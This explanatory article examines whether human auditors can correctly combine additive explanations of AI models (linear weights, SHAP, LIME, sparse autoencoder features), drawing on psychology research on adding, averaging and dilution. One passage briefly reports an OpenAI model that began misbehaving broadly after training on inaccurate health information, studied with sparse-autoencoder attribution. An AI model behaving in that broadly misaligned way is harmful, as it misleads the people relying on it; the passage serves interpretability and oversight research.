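# Can people reason correctly about explanations that add up many features?

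## What is an additive explanation, and what must an auditor do with it?

An additive explanation presents the result of an AI model's computation as a sum. Each feature contributes a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the model's output or, in some newer methods, a state inside the model. An auditor is anyone who uses explanations to check what a model does or will do, such as a regulator, a bank's risk officer, or a safety researcher at an AI company.

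Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that starts each application at a base of 0 and approves those that end above 0. One applicant's explanation lists +3 for income, +2 for savings and −4 for debts. The sum is +1, so the bank approves the loan. Each of the three numbers is a contribution, the signed amount that one feature adds to the output in one case.

An auditor can ask what the model will output in this case, and what it would output if the debt contribution were halved. Adding the three numbers gives +1, so the loan is approved. Halving the debt contribution changes −4 to −2, which raises the score to +3, and the loan is still approved, by a wider margin. The arithmetic is easy with three small whole numbers, but these are different kinds of question, and researchers use both to test whether someone understands a model.

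This way of testing understanding goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They criticized researchers for judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". One test they proposed instead is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The prediction is judged only against that output, so an auditor who predicted approval was correct even if the applicant defaults within a year and the approval proves to be a mistake. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the explanation, the input and the output, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The model would reject the loan if debt contributed −6, or if savings contributed nothing, which would leave 3 − 4 = −1.

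In a common variant of counterfactual simulation, used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people see an input that has already been changed and predict the output for it. This is easier to run at scale than asking every participant to invent a change. The question about the halved debt contribution is of this sort. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) kept closer to the original task by asking participants to pick one attribute and move a slider as little as possible to flip the prediction. Participants did worse at this than at forward simulation, which the researchers attributed to having to reason backwards.

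A well-built test of an explanation measures only what the explanation adds. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict another model's answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one, and scored the explanation by the gain in accuracy. Because the predictor was a machine, the gain shows how much usable information the explanation holds, but not whether a person could extract it.

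### Three kinds of sum

Sums turn up in explanations for quite different reasons, and what an auditor may do with one depends on where it came from.

A linear model is a sum by design. It multiplies each feature's value by a fixed number, the weight, and adds the products to the base:

output = base + weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

The loan contributions could have arisen like this:

| Feature | Value (thousands) | Weight | Contribution |
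|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 0.1 | +3 |
| Savings | 10 | 0.2 | +2 |
| Debts | 8 | −0.5 | −4 |

The weights are the same for every applicant, but the contributions vary. An auditor who has the weights can calculate anyone's score, and she knows that another 1,000 in savings adds 0.2 to it whatever the person earns. If she has only the contributions in the last column, she knows about only one applicant.

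A linear model's weights explain it completely, because they are the model. This is why linear models have a reputation for being easy to understand, though *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin gave one reason for doubt in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, we can't reasonably expect any user to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

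A plain linear model also cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates this with house prices. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000. In a model without interaction, a big size adds 100,000 and a good location adds 50,000, so a big house in a good location costs 300,000. In the chapter's other model, it costs 400,000. The extra 100,000 comes from the combination of size and location, and no single figure describes the effect of size, because a big size adds 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one.

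Neural networks and other complex models can contain a great many interactions. Feature attribution methods write their predictions as sums anyway, by giving each feature a signed contribution to one prediction. The two best known are LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, and SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that both methods share one form:

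f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case x, φ₀ is the base value, and each other φ is one feature's contribution. The two sides are exactly equal for SHAP but only approximately equal for LIME.

LIME gets its numbers by running the model on many altered copies of the case, made for instance by deleting words from a text. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. If the fit holds at all, it holds only near that one case. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model being explained is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

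SHAP starts from the average prediction, called the base value, then reveals the features of the case one at a time and records how far each moves the expected prediction. When features interact, the order matters, so SHAP averages over every possible order. If the four types of house are equally common, SHAP gives the 400,000 house a base value of 250,000, plus 87,500 for size and 62,500 for location. The total is exactly right, but the interaction is included in the two contributions and no longer shown separately. A different model with no interaction could produce the same three numbers.

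Even for a linear model, a SHAP contribution usually differs from weight times value. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, it equals the weight times the difference between the value and its average. If the average applicant owes 6,000, this applicant's debts of 8,000 contribute −0.5 × (8 − 6) = −1 instead of the −4 in the table, and the remaining −3 is included in the base value. Halving the debts to 4,000 changes the contribution from −1 to +1, so the score rises by 2 points, as it did before. An auditor who halves the printed −1 to −0.5 would wrongly calculate a rise of only 0.5 points.

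A prediction can have more than one SHAP explanation. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions meets three conditions they consider desirable. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof assumes a rule for what the model would output when only some of the features are known, and the choice of rule affects the contributions.

Feature importance is cruder than attribution because it scores how much a feature mattered without giving the direction. For the loan, dropping the signs might leave scores of 3, 2 and 4. The debts have the highest score, but the auditor cannot tell an approval from a refusal, since four of the eight ways of restoring the signs give a positive total. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compares signed attribution with a version of feature importance that keeps the amounts that support the prediction and sets the amounts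 that oppose it to zero. The loan scores would then be 3, 2 and 0, and the explanation would no longer show that the debts mattered.

The newest additive explanations describe the inside of a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which predicts the next piece of text. Each position in a list is called a neuron, and most neurons do not stand for a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

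A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions that add together. (Here, a feature is a direction inside the network that stands for a concept, not an input such as income.) In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to hold five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent most of the time, the network arranged all five like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Larger networks can fit many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

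A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ bias + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The method does not name the features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic way to label them, which is to show another language model texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. The auditor ends up with a sum of labelled concepts such as "Byzantine Empire" or "meningitis symptoms". Unlike "income" or "debts", each of these labels is a guess that someone has to check. The hope is that each feature makes sense on its own, which Ayonrinde, Pearce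 and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider necessary for understanding the features at all.

But this sum gives the approximate state of one layer, not the model's output. Later layers process that state nonlinearly, so features can reinforce or suppress each other's effects on the answer. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) kept or removed features in many combinations and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. In all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, a fitted sum of separate effects did not account for some of the variation, though often only a little. Even the first step, from features to activations, may need more than addition. Standard sparse autoencoders have no interaction terms. *PolySAE* (2026) adds them on the grounds that meanings do not always add up, as when "administrators" means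 something beyond its stem and suffix.

### Why an auditor needs to predict

An auditor has to judge, from the cases she has seen, how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has checked. Running the model on an input she already has usually takes seconds, but Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a system built for a complex task is almost never completely testable, because nobody can list every scenario in which it may fail. She uses her judgement to decide what to test next or whether to approve the system. Forward simulation, in which she predicts the model's output on a known input, checks whether she is in a position to make that judgement. Bin Rawshan and colleagues accordingly treat it as a basis for auditing, among other uses of explanations.

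Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which an explanation did help someone predict how a classifier would behave on new data. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Anyone who sees this can expect the classifier to make mistakes on texts from other sources, even without testing it on them.

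That auditor spotted one suspicious term, though, and didn't add anything up. Much of the work with internal features is similar, and Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for this kind of task, finding concepts that nobody knew to look for. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had begun to misbehave broadly after training on inaccurate health information. Their sparse autoencoders typically have 2 million features, too many to test one at a time, so they estimated each feature's contribution to the bad answers with a first-order approximation, which treats the effect as proportional to the change in the feature. They used these estimates to select the top 100 features, then tested what each one did by strengthening or weakening it and having another model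 grade the new answers.

Predicting what a model will do from the explanation is harder. A suspicious +3 does not settle the outcome if another feature contributes −4. To use a sum of contributions for prediction, an auditor needs three abilities, and she may have one and lack another. She has to understand each term, which means knowing that −4 for debts pushes towards refusal and whether that number is measured from zero or from the average applicant. She has to combine the terms, which is easy with three whole numbers but may not be with thirty decimals. She also has to know when the sum does not apply, for example because the new case is too different from the explained one or because a later layer has yet to act on the total.

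## How do people combine several pieces of evidence in their heads?

An auditor who understands every contribution in an explanation still has to combine them. Psychologists have studied how people combine evidence since the 1960s, mostly with everyday material such as adjectives describing a stranger, items in a gift set or a patient's symptoms. They call each piece of evidence a cue, which plays the same part in a judgement as a feature does in an explanation.

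Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Norman Anderson's information integration theory, which divides a judgement into three steps. *Modeling Emotional Valence Integration From Voice and Touch* calls them valuation, integration and response. Someone judging a job candidate first decides how good each quality is, then combines these values into one impression, and then turns the impression into an answer, such as a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A reader of an additive explanation can skip the first step, because the explanation gives her the values. She still has to integrate them, and Anderson wanted to know which rule people use to do that.

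### Adding and averaging

Suppose an interviewer knows that a candidate has one excellent quality, worth +5, and then learns of a mildly good one, worth +1. Adding the values raises her rating of the candidate from 5 to 6, but averaging them lowers it to 3, so learning of a good quality makes the candidate look worse.

Researchers can distinguish averaging from adding only if the number of items varies. When every candidate has exactly two qualities, averaging gives half the value that adding gives, and a researcher can't tell from the ratings which rule a participant used. Anderson therefore mixed descriptions of different lengths. In one experiment, participants judged the statesmanship of US presidents from one or two biographical paragraphs. A middling paragraph raised the judgement when it joined an unfavourable one and lowered it when it joined a favourable one. Adding cannot produce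 this pattern, because the middling paragraph would shift both judgements in the same direction.

The simplest averaging rule gives each item a weight that does not depend on how favourable the item is. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) discuss results that this rule cannot explain. One explanation is that people give unfavourable items more weight than favourable ones. Whether people add or average also depends on what they think the items belong to. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants rated economic status from sets of incomes. Their ratings followed the sum when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, and the average when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group.

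*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) found that people averaged the values of two items instead of adding them, even when both were amounts of money. The researchers asked 63 students to imagine winning a scholarship, which was either a $1,750 tuition credit or the same credit plus $15 for textbooks. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the scholarship's generosity at 4.29 without the book money and 3.34 with it. The paradox is that people who put such packages together don't expect this. When 50 other students were asked which scholarship would seem more generous, 32 chose the one with the book money.

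Small negative items had a similar effect. Students rated a $750 fine for littering as more severe on its own (5.83 out of 7) than together with two hours of community service (5.22). Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, extended the finding to arguments, which are independent of each other, whereas the parts of a product may not be. They showed 34 smokers either a health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. Those who read two reasons were more inclined to quit (5.36) than those who read all ten (3.90).

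None of these questions has a right answer, so a student who finds $15 for books petty has not made an arithmetic mistake. Research on the "negative footprint illusion" is closer to an auditor's task because the correct answer is a sum. People estimate the environmental impact of a set of ordinary buildings, or of the same buildings plus some energy-efficient ones. The extra buildings can only add to the total, yet people give lower estimates when they are included. *When A+B < A* compared novices with graduates in energy systems and found no difference between them, so the illusion does not come from ignorance of the subject. According to *The negative footprint illusion in environmental impact estimates*, the illusion disappears when researchers first prompt participants to think in terms of sums. This suggests that people can add but often don't realise that the question requires it.

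### One package or two

Most of the people who averaged in these experiments saw only one package. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls this separate evaluation, and calls seeing the options side by side joint evaluation. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia, 2018) found that people tend to average in separate evaluation and add in joint evaluation. When law professors judged candidates for a faculty post, adding middling publications to a CV that already listed a better publication hurt a candidate judged alone but helped the same candidate in a direct comparison. In another study in the paper, each additional mildly favourable item lowered the judgement slightly further in separate evaluation and raised it slightly further in joint evaluation.

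This finding also weakens the original paradox. In the scholarship experiment, the students who chose what to offer saw both packages, while the students who rated them saw only one, so the groups differed both in their role and in what they saw. *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger, Mata and Ihmels, 2014) varied the two separately. People who saw both packages preferred the larger one whatever their role, and people who saw only one rated it about the same whichever it was. That result doesn't fit averaging, but it isn't evidence of adding either, because someone who adds would value $1,765 less than 1% more than $1,750, and a seven-point scale is too coarse to show that difference.

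A larger replication also points to a weaker effect. In one of the original studies, 42 people said what they would pay for an iPod, with or without a free song download, and the download lowered the average offer from about $242 to $177. The marketing firm Speero repeated this with 596 people in *Does the Presenter's Paradox Actually Work in Digital Marketing?* and found a gap of only $11, small enough to be chance (p = 0.17). In its test of the smoking lists, the short list made the consequences seem more serious, but the long list made smoking seem riskier. The effect was generally weak across six other products, and a spare battery raised the estimated value of a camera by about $50.

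A related effect has held up better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one option at a time judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's work in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. A later conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that the 403 participants rated the smaller option higher by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations in three studies, against 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original. Support for "more is better" in side-by-side comparison was weaker. However, Hsee attributes the effect to ease of judgement rather than averaging. He argues that people who see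 one option rely on whatever is easy to judge in isolation, and they can easily tell that broken dishes are bad but not whether 31 intact dishes is a lot.

Attention to the parts also seems to matter. Weaver and colleagues told some students to form a general impression of the scholarship and others to memorise its components. Students who formed a general impression expected to be less happy with the book money (4.85) than without it (6.00), while those who memorised the components showed no significant difference (6.69 and 6.44). This is tentative evidence, since the four groups totalled only about 45 people, but it agrees with the footprint studies.

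### Dilution

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described a more extreme case, the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the effect of useful information. Weaver, Hock and Garcia explain that the extra items in these studies were deliberately irrelevant. For example, someone predicting a student's grades might learn that he studies 30 hours a week, and then learn his favourite colour. Researchers test whether knowing the colour lowers the predicted grades.

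An experiment by the psychologist James Shanteau shows the arithmetic most clearly, because its evidence really does add up. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe it. One box holds 70% white and 30% red beads, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter draws beads from one of them, putting each back before drawing the next, and participants estimate the probability that it is the mostly white box. If both boxes are equally likely at the start, each white bead multiplies the odds in favour of the white box by 7/3, and each red bead divides them by 7/3. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding:

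log odds = 0.85 × (number of white beads − number of red beads)

Every white bead therefore contributes +0.85 and every red bead −0.85. Two white beads give a total of 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 84%. Each of the next two pairs had one white and one red bead, which cancel out, so the answer should have stayed at 84%. Participants' average estimate was 69.3% after two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six. Someone who averages the contributions would also lower their estimate, because the average per bead falls from 0.85 to 0.42 and then to 0.28 while the total stays the same.

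A drop like this may be reasonable when the evidence comes from another person. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, note that speakers often want to persuade, so listeners must allow for a hidden agenda. If an advocate offers only a weak argument, the listener may conclude that there was no stronger one. This cannot explain the drop with the beads, which came out of the box at random. It also should not apply to an explanation that lists every feature by a fixed rule, although a reader might still treat the list as if someone had chosen what to include.

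Hotaling and colleagues looked for dilution in a task without numbers or words. Their 19 participants decided whether a face belonged to the Jones or the Smith family. The researchers made the top and bottom halves of each face separately, blending two faces in varying proportions so that each half gave weak, medium or strong evidence. Participants were 1.4 percentage points more accurate when the halves formed a normal face than when they saw the stronger half alone, but 1.9 points less accurate when the halves were shifted apart sideways. Accuracy fell most clearly when a split face paired a weak half with a strong one.

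According to the researchers, people see a normal face as a whole and combine its halves automatically, but they have to combine a split face deliberately, by switching attention between the parts. If a strong half points to the right answer 75% of the time and a weak half 55%, someone who switches evenly between them will be right 65% of the time, which is worse than looking at the strong half alone. The effects are small, and a face is very different from a table of numbers. But a table of contributions, like a split face, has to be combined deliberately, because nobody sees a column of numbers as its total.

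### Judging from many cues

A second line of research appears to show the opposite, that adding comes naturally. In a multiple-cue judgement task, participants see many cases, each described by several cues, and learn from feedback to predict a number. In one standard version, used in *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, they judge how poisonous a fictional bug is from its legs, eyes, head and body. Juslin (2015) reviews this work in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, including papers by Brehmer and by Karelaia and Hogarth. Simple linear models usually describe people's judgements well, even when the cues interact.

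Juslin, who proposed an account of such judgements with Karlsson and Olsson in 2008, attributes this to deliberate thought, in which people consider one cue at a time and adjust their estimate after each by an amount that doesn't depend on the other cues. But he counts a weighted average as additive too, and thinks it is the usual form. This is consistent with Anderson, because in most of these tasks every case has the same cues. With four cues in every case, an average is a quarter of the sum, so a linear model fits both equally well. This research therefore shows that people tend to leave out interactions, but not that they add rather than average when the number of items varies.

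Taking one item at a time can itself produce averaging. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* describes averaging as one of the two best-supported findings about human judgement, and links it to step-by-step adjustment. An adder adds each new item to the old estimate. An adjuster moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new item:

new estimate = old estimate + share × (new item − old estimate)

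With a share of one half, someone who starts at +5 and then sees +1 moves to +3. The order now matters, even when the sum is the same. The items +5, +1, +1 lead to 5, then 3, then 2, whereas +1, +1, +5 lead to 1, 1 and 3, though both sets add up to 7. The same work reports a strong recency effect, meaning that later items had more influence than earlier ones.

Even people who know what each cue means may combine the cues poorly. Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people, and experts in particular, are much better at choosing the relevant information than at integrating it. He recommended letting experts name the cues and the direction in which each one points, then using a formula to combine them. Even improper linear models, whose weights have not been optimised (for example, because all cues have the same weight), often predicted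 outcomes better than the experts did. With an additive explanation, a method selects and scores the features and a person combines them, which is the reverse of what Dawes recommended.

Juslin reports that people who had bet on football regularly for at least ten years translated betting odds into probabilities very accurately. But when researchers added a likely result to an unlikely one, so that both had to happen for the bet to pay, the bettors thought the combined bet was more likely to win than the unlikely result alone, and would pay more for it. The combined bet must be less likely, but the average of the two probabilities is higher than the probability of the unlikely result. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* describes a milder form of this problem in tasks with several cues. People have rule-like beliefs about each cue, such as that fever suggests pneumonia, but combine the cues informally,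 which researchers have used to explain why their judgements are inconsistent.

People do much better when they know they should add. In an experiment by Juslin and colleagues, 30 participants worked through medical diagnosis problems that required combining the frequency of a disease with the strength of a test result. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a positive test multiplies the odds by 9. The new odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. In base-10 log odds, the same problem is −0.95 + 0.95 = 0. Half the participants learned only what the numbers meant, and the other half also learned how to combine them. Participants did poorly with ordinary probabilities even after instruction, but with log odds and instruction, the median participant agreed perfectly with the correct answers. This is the most encouraging result for additive explanations, though participants had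 only two numbers to combine and had been taught to add them.

### How many variables at once?

An explanation with many features may also exceed what a person can hold in mind. The usual evidence for a limit is *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), in which Halford and colleagues asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Participants were slower and less accurate when an interaction involved four variables rather than three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four variables together.

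This limit applies to variables that a person has to consider together. In the house price example, the effect of size depends on location, so a buyer has to think about both at once. If their combined effect also depended on whether the house had a garden, she would have to think about all three. A sum, however, can be worked out in steps. To add +3, +2 and −4, a reader first gets 5, can then forget the +3 and +2, and adds −4 to get 1. However long the list is, she only needs to keep the running total and the next number in mind.

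Halford's result therefore gives no reason to think that people cannot add ten contributions. But errors accumulate in long sums. Adding thirty contributions takes 29 additions, and someone who gets each one right 99% of the time will get the total right only about 75% of the time. This hardly matters if the auditor uses a pencil or a calculator, but it matters more if they look down the list and form an impression.

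People run short of mental capacity when cues interact, and they may then stop combining cues altogether. According to *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, experiments have repeatedly found that when a linear rule does not work, for instance because the cues' effects multiply instead of adding, people tend to judge a new case by how similar it is to cases they remember.

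### Several causes of one effect

A contribution reads naturally as a cause: the debts pushed the score down. So it is also useful to know how people combine causes. Vadillo, Ortega-Castro and colleagues (2014), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One, but How Much?*, gave participants the effects of single causes and asked about pairs. In one story, each of two substances turns people's eyes pink 40% of the time. There are three obvious ways to predict what both will do together. Adding gives 80% and averaging gives 40%. If the causes work independently, the correct rule is one that researchers call noisy-OR, which subtracts the cases in which both would have worked:

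0.4 + 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.64

The researchers offered choices for which the rules give different answers. A third substance worked 64% of the time and a fourth never worked. Under noisy-OR, the two 40% substances together are just as good as the third and fourth together, but under adding or averaging they are better. Most participants, including 12- and 13-year-olds and psychology students, preferred the two 40% substances. The preference persisted in a new story that presented the probabilities as frequencies or pie charts.

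To tell adding from averaging, the researchers then asked 58 students about substances that worked 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time. The students chose the 75% and 100% substances more often when they were alone than when they were combined with the 0% substance. Neither adding nor noisy-OR predicts this, because under both rules a substance that never works shouldn't affect the result. Averaging does predict it, since 100% and 0% average to 50%. The students also showed no reliable preference for a product that included the 100% substance over one made from two 50% substances, although the first was certain to work.

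When participants gave numbers, the most common answers for two equal causes were the exact sum and the exact average. This matters for interpreting the other experiments, most of which report only group means. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* notes that strategies that do not integrate cues can predict the same results as integration. A group mean halfway between two cues could come from people who average, or from a group in which half use only one cue and half use only the other. The individual answers from Vadillo and colleagues are better evidence, because a person who answers 40 to "40% and 40%" has clearly not added, though she may have either averaged or repeated one of the numbers.

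The same person may use different rules for different questions. In a version with biased coins, participants' choices fitted noisy-OR, but when asked for the chance of winning with two tosses of a 40% coin, most said 40% or 80%. Most people gave the correct number in only one version. Its 30 participants, who were engineering and medical students, read about an alien planet with dangers that killed in unrelated ways, and saw the risks as rows of smiley faces and skulls. Most correctly gave 75% for two 50% dangers, but a third gave 50% or 100%. The researchers changed the story, the format and the type of student together, so it is unclear which of these helped.

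### Errors to expect from readers of additive explanations

None of these experiments involved an AI model, so applying their results to auditors is an extrapolation. It is a bigger extrapolation for the experiments on scholarships and faces than for those on beads, buildings and log odds, where the right answer was a sum. Still, the results predict specific errors. The loan with contributions of +3 for income, +2 for savings and −4 for debts can illustrate them.

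| How the reader combines the numbers | Calculation | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 3 + 2 − 4 | +1 | approval |
| Averages them equally | (3 + 2 − 4) / 3 | +0.33 | approval |
| Averages, counting the negative number twice | (3 + 2 − 4 − 4) / 4 | −0.75 | refusal |
| Moves halfway towards each new number | 3, then 2.5, then −0.75 | −0.75 | refusal |

A reader who averages the items with equal weight still predicts the right decision when the base is zero, because an average has the same sign as the sum. In that case, testers cannot distinguish her from a reader who adds by asking a yes-or-no question with a threshold of zero. She can go wrong when the base is not zero. With a base of −0.5, the true score is +0.5 and the bank approves the loan, but adding the base to her average gives −0.17. The other two readers go wrong even with a base of zero, because they give extra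 weight to unfavourable items or to recent ones. The shares in the table are only illustrative.

The best-supported prediction is that small contributions will dilute large ones. If the explanation also listed ten minor features at +0.1 each, the score would rise from +1 to +2, but the average would fall from 0.33 to 0.15. Someone who averages would become less confident of approval even though the case for it had become stronger. Features that contribute exactly zero would have a similar effect, as the useless substance did. The studies with beads, buildings and substances all support this prediction, but the iPod study replicated only weakly, which is a reason not to expect a large effect everywhere.

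Readers should also make more of these errors when they see a single explanation than when they see two side by side. An auditor who sees one applicant with +3 and later another with +3, +1 and +1 may think the first has the higher score. If she sees both together, she is more likely to notice that the second has the same +3 plus two more positive contributions. People might therefore answer more accurately when a counterfactual question shows the original and changed cases together than when they do two separate forward simulations. This prediction is more speculative because the evidence for it comes mainly from judgements of merit and value, and the footprint illusion can persist even when people compare the options directly.

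If the model contains interactions, a reader who adds the contributions perfectly can still be wrong about a new case. The multiple-cue experiments suggest that she will assume each contribution stays the same, as if size had the same effect in every location. Participants in those experiments had to discover the interaction from feedback, whereas an auditor may have been warned about it. But even with a warning, she wouldn't know how much each contribution changes, and with more than about four interacting variables, she probably couldn't combine the numbers in her head if she had them.

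## Can people predict a linear model's output from its weights?

A linear model is the easiest case for readers of additive explanations, because once they have the weights they only need to do the arithmetic. Researchers have tested this with sums of two terms, sums of a few dozen, and sums with a term for every word in a hotel review. People predict well from two weights, but from eight they predict slightly worse than people who see no weights. With longer sums, they seem to learn what single terms do without being able to predict the total.

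### Two weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway, and the same prediction from the model, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights.

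The two-feature model was:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, this gives 700,000 + 1,240,000 − 260,000 = 1,680,000, or $1.7 million after rounding. The eight-feature model had the same two weights and constant, plus six more terms.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model as a baseline. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the true price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers had expected, people who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw eight weights did worst, and people with hidden weights, who had only the practice apartments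 to go on, fell in between.

The researchers had not predicted the poor result for eight weights and found it in a later analysis. However, it recurred in their second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to match those in the rest of the United States. The published test statistics imply that revealing two weights lowered the average error, while revealing eight raised it by about 30% as much in the first experiment and about 40% as much in the second.

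It is odd that people made worse predictions with eight weights than with two, because the eight-weight display contained everything in the two-weight display. Someone who ignored the six extra terms would have come within about $75,000 of the model's exact prediction for each of the ten ordinary apartments, and would have matched it after rounding. Participants couldn't have known this, but it means that the extra terms made it harder to use two terms that people could otherwise use well. This could happen because the weak terms diluted the strong ones or because participants gave up on the arithmetic, and we can't tell which from average errors.

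The number of terms may not be the only cause. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to account for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that some people found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. They also tested only one model of each size. Bin Rawshan and colleagues have since run a study with linear models of three and six weights.

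A pilot study for the third experiment suggests that people can even apply two weights from memory. Participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than the other groups did. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the weights and were pricing new apartments at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

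Being able to predict the model did not lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the simple model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped them, since it was more accurate on average than they were. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference between these two groups.

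### Missing a large error

The last two apartments in the test had unusual layouts. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million. In the first two experiments, people who could see the bathroom weight corrected less for this overpricing than people who couldn't. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. For that apartment, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's.

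In the third experiment, visible weights made no difference for either apartment. Participants had estimated all twelve prices before they heard of the model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why this might matter. The first is information overload. A display full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd, but people who have already priced it without the display have had a chance to notice. The second is anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the weights had guessed more accurately, which in this case meant higher, so anchoring would have pulled their final estimates higher too.

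The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider it. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated predictions, both for the earlier apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Among participants who saw the message, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

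The effect came back without the anchor, so it does not depend on it. The evidence for overload is weaker. The message told people about the oddity and also asked them to act on it, so it could have helped people who had already noticed the three bathrooms but trusted the model anyway. Nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed them. Visible weights could well encourage people to trust the model, because someone who sees that each of the three bathrooms adds $350,000 knows why the price is so high and may accept that reason.

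Two weights and a constant are also not much information. If information overload were the cause, showing eight weights should have done more harm than showing two. Tests for this difference in the first two experiments gave p = 0.07 and p = 0.13, so it may exist, but the data do not establish it. For the 350-square-foot apartment, part of the effect may have remained after people saw the message (p = 0.10). Overload is therefore a plausible explanation, and the researchers say only that the results are consistent with it.

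Whatever the cause, seeing the model's two weights helped people predict its output but made them less likely to correct its worst mistakes. The weights were still useful to someone looking for mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design the odd apartments.

### When the sum is not yet the output

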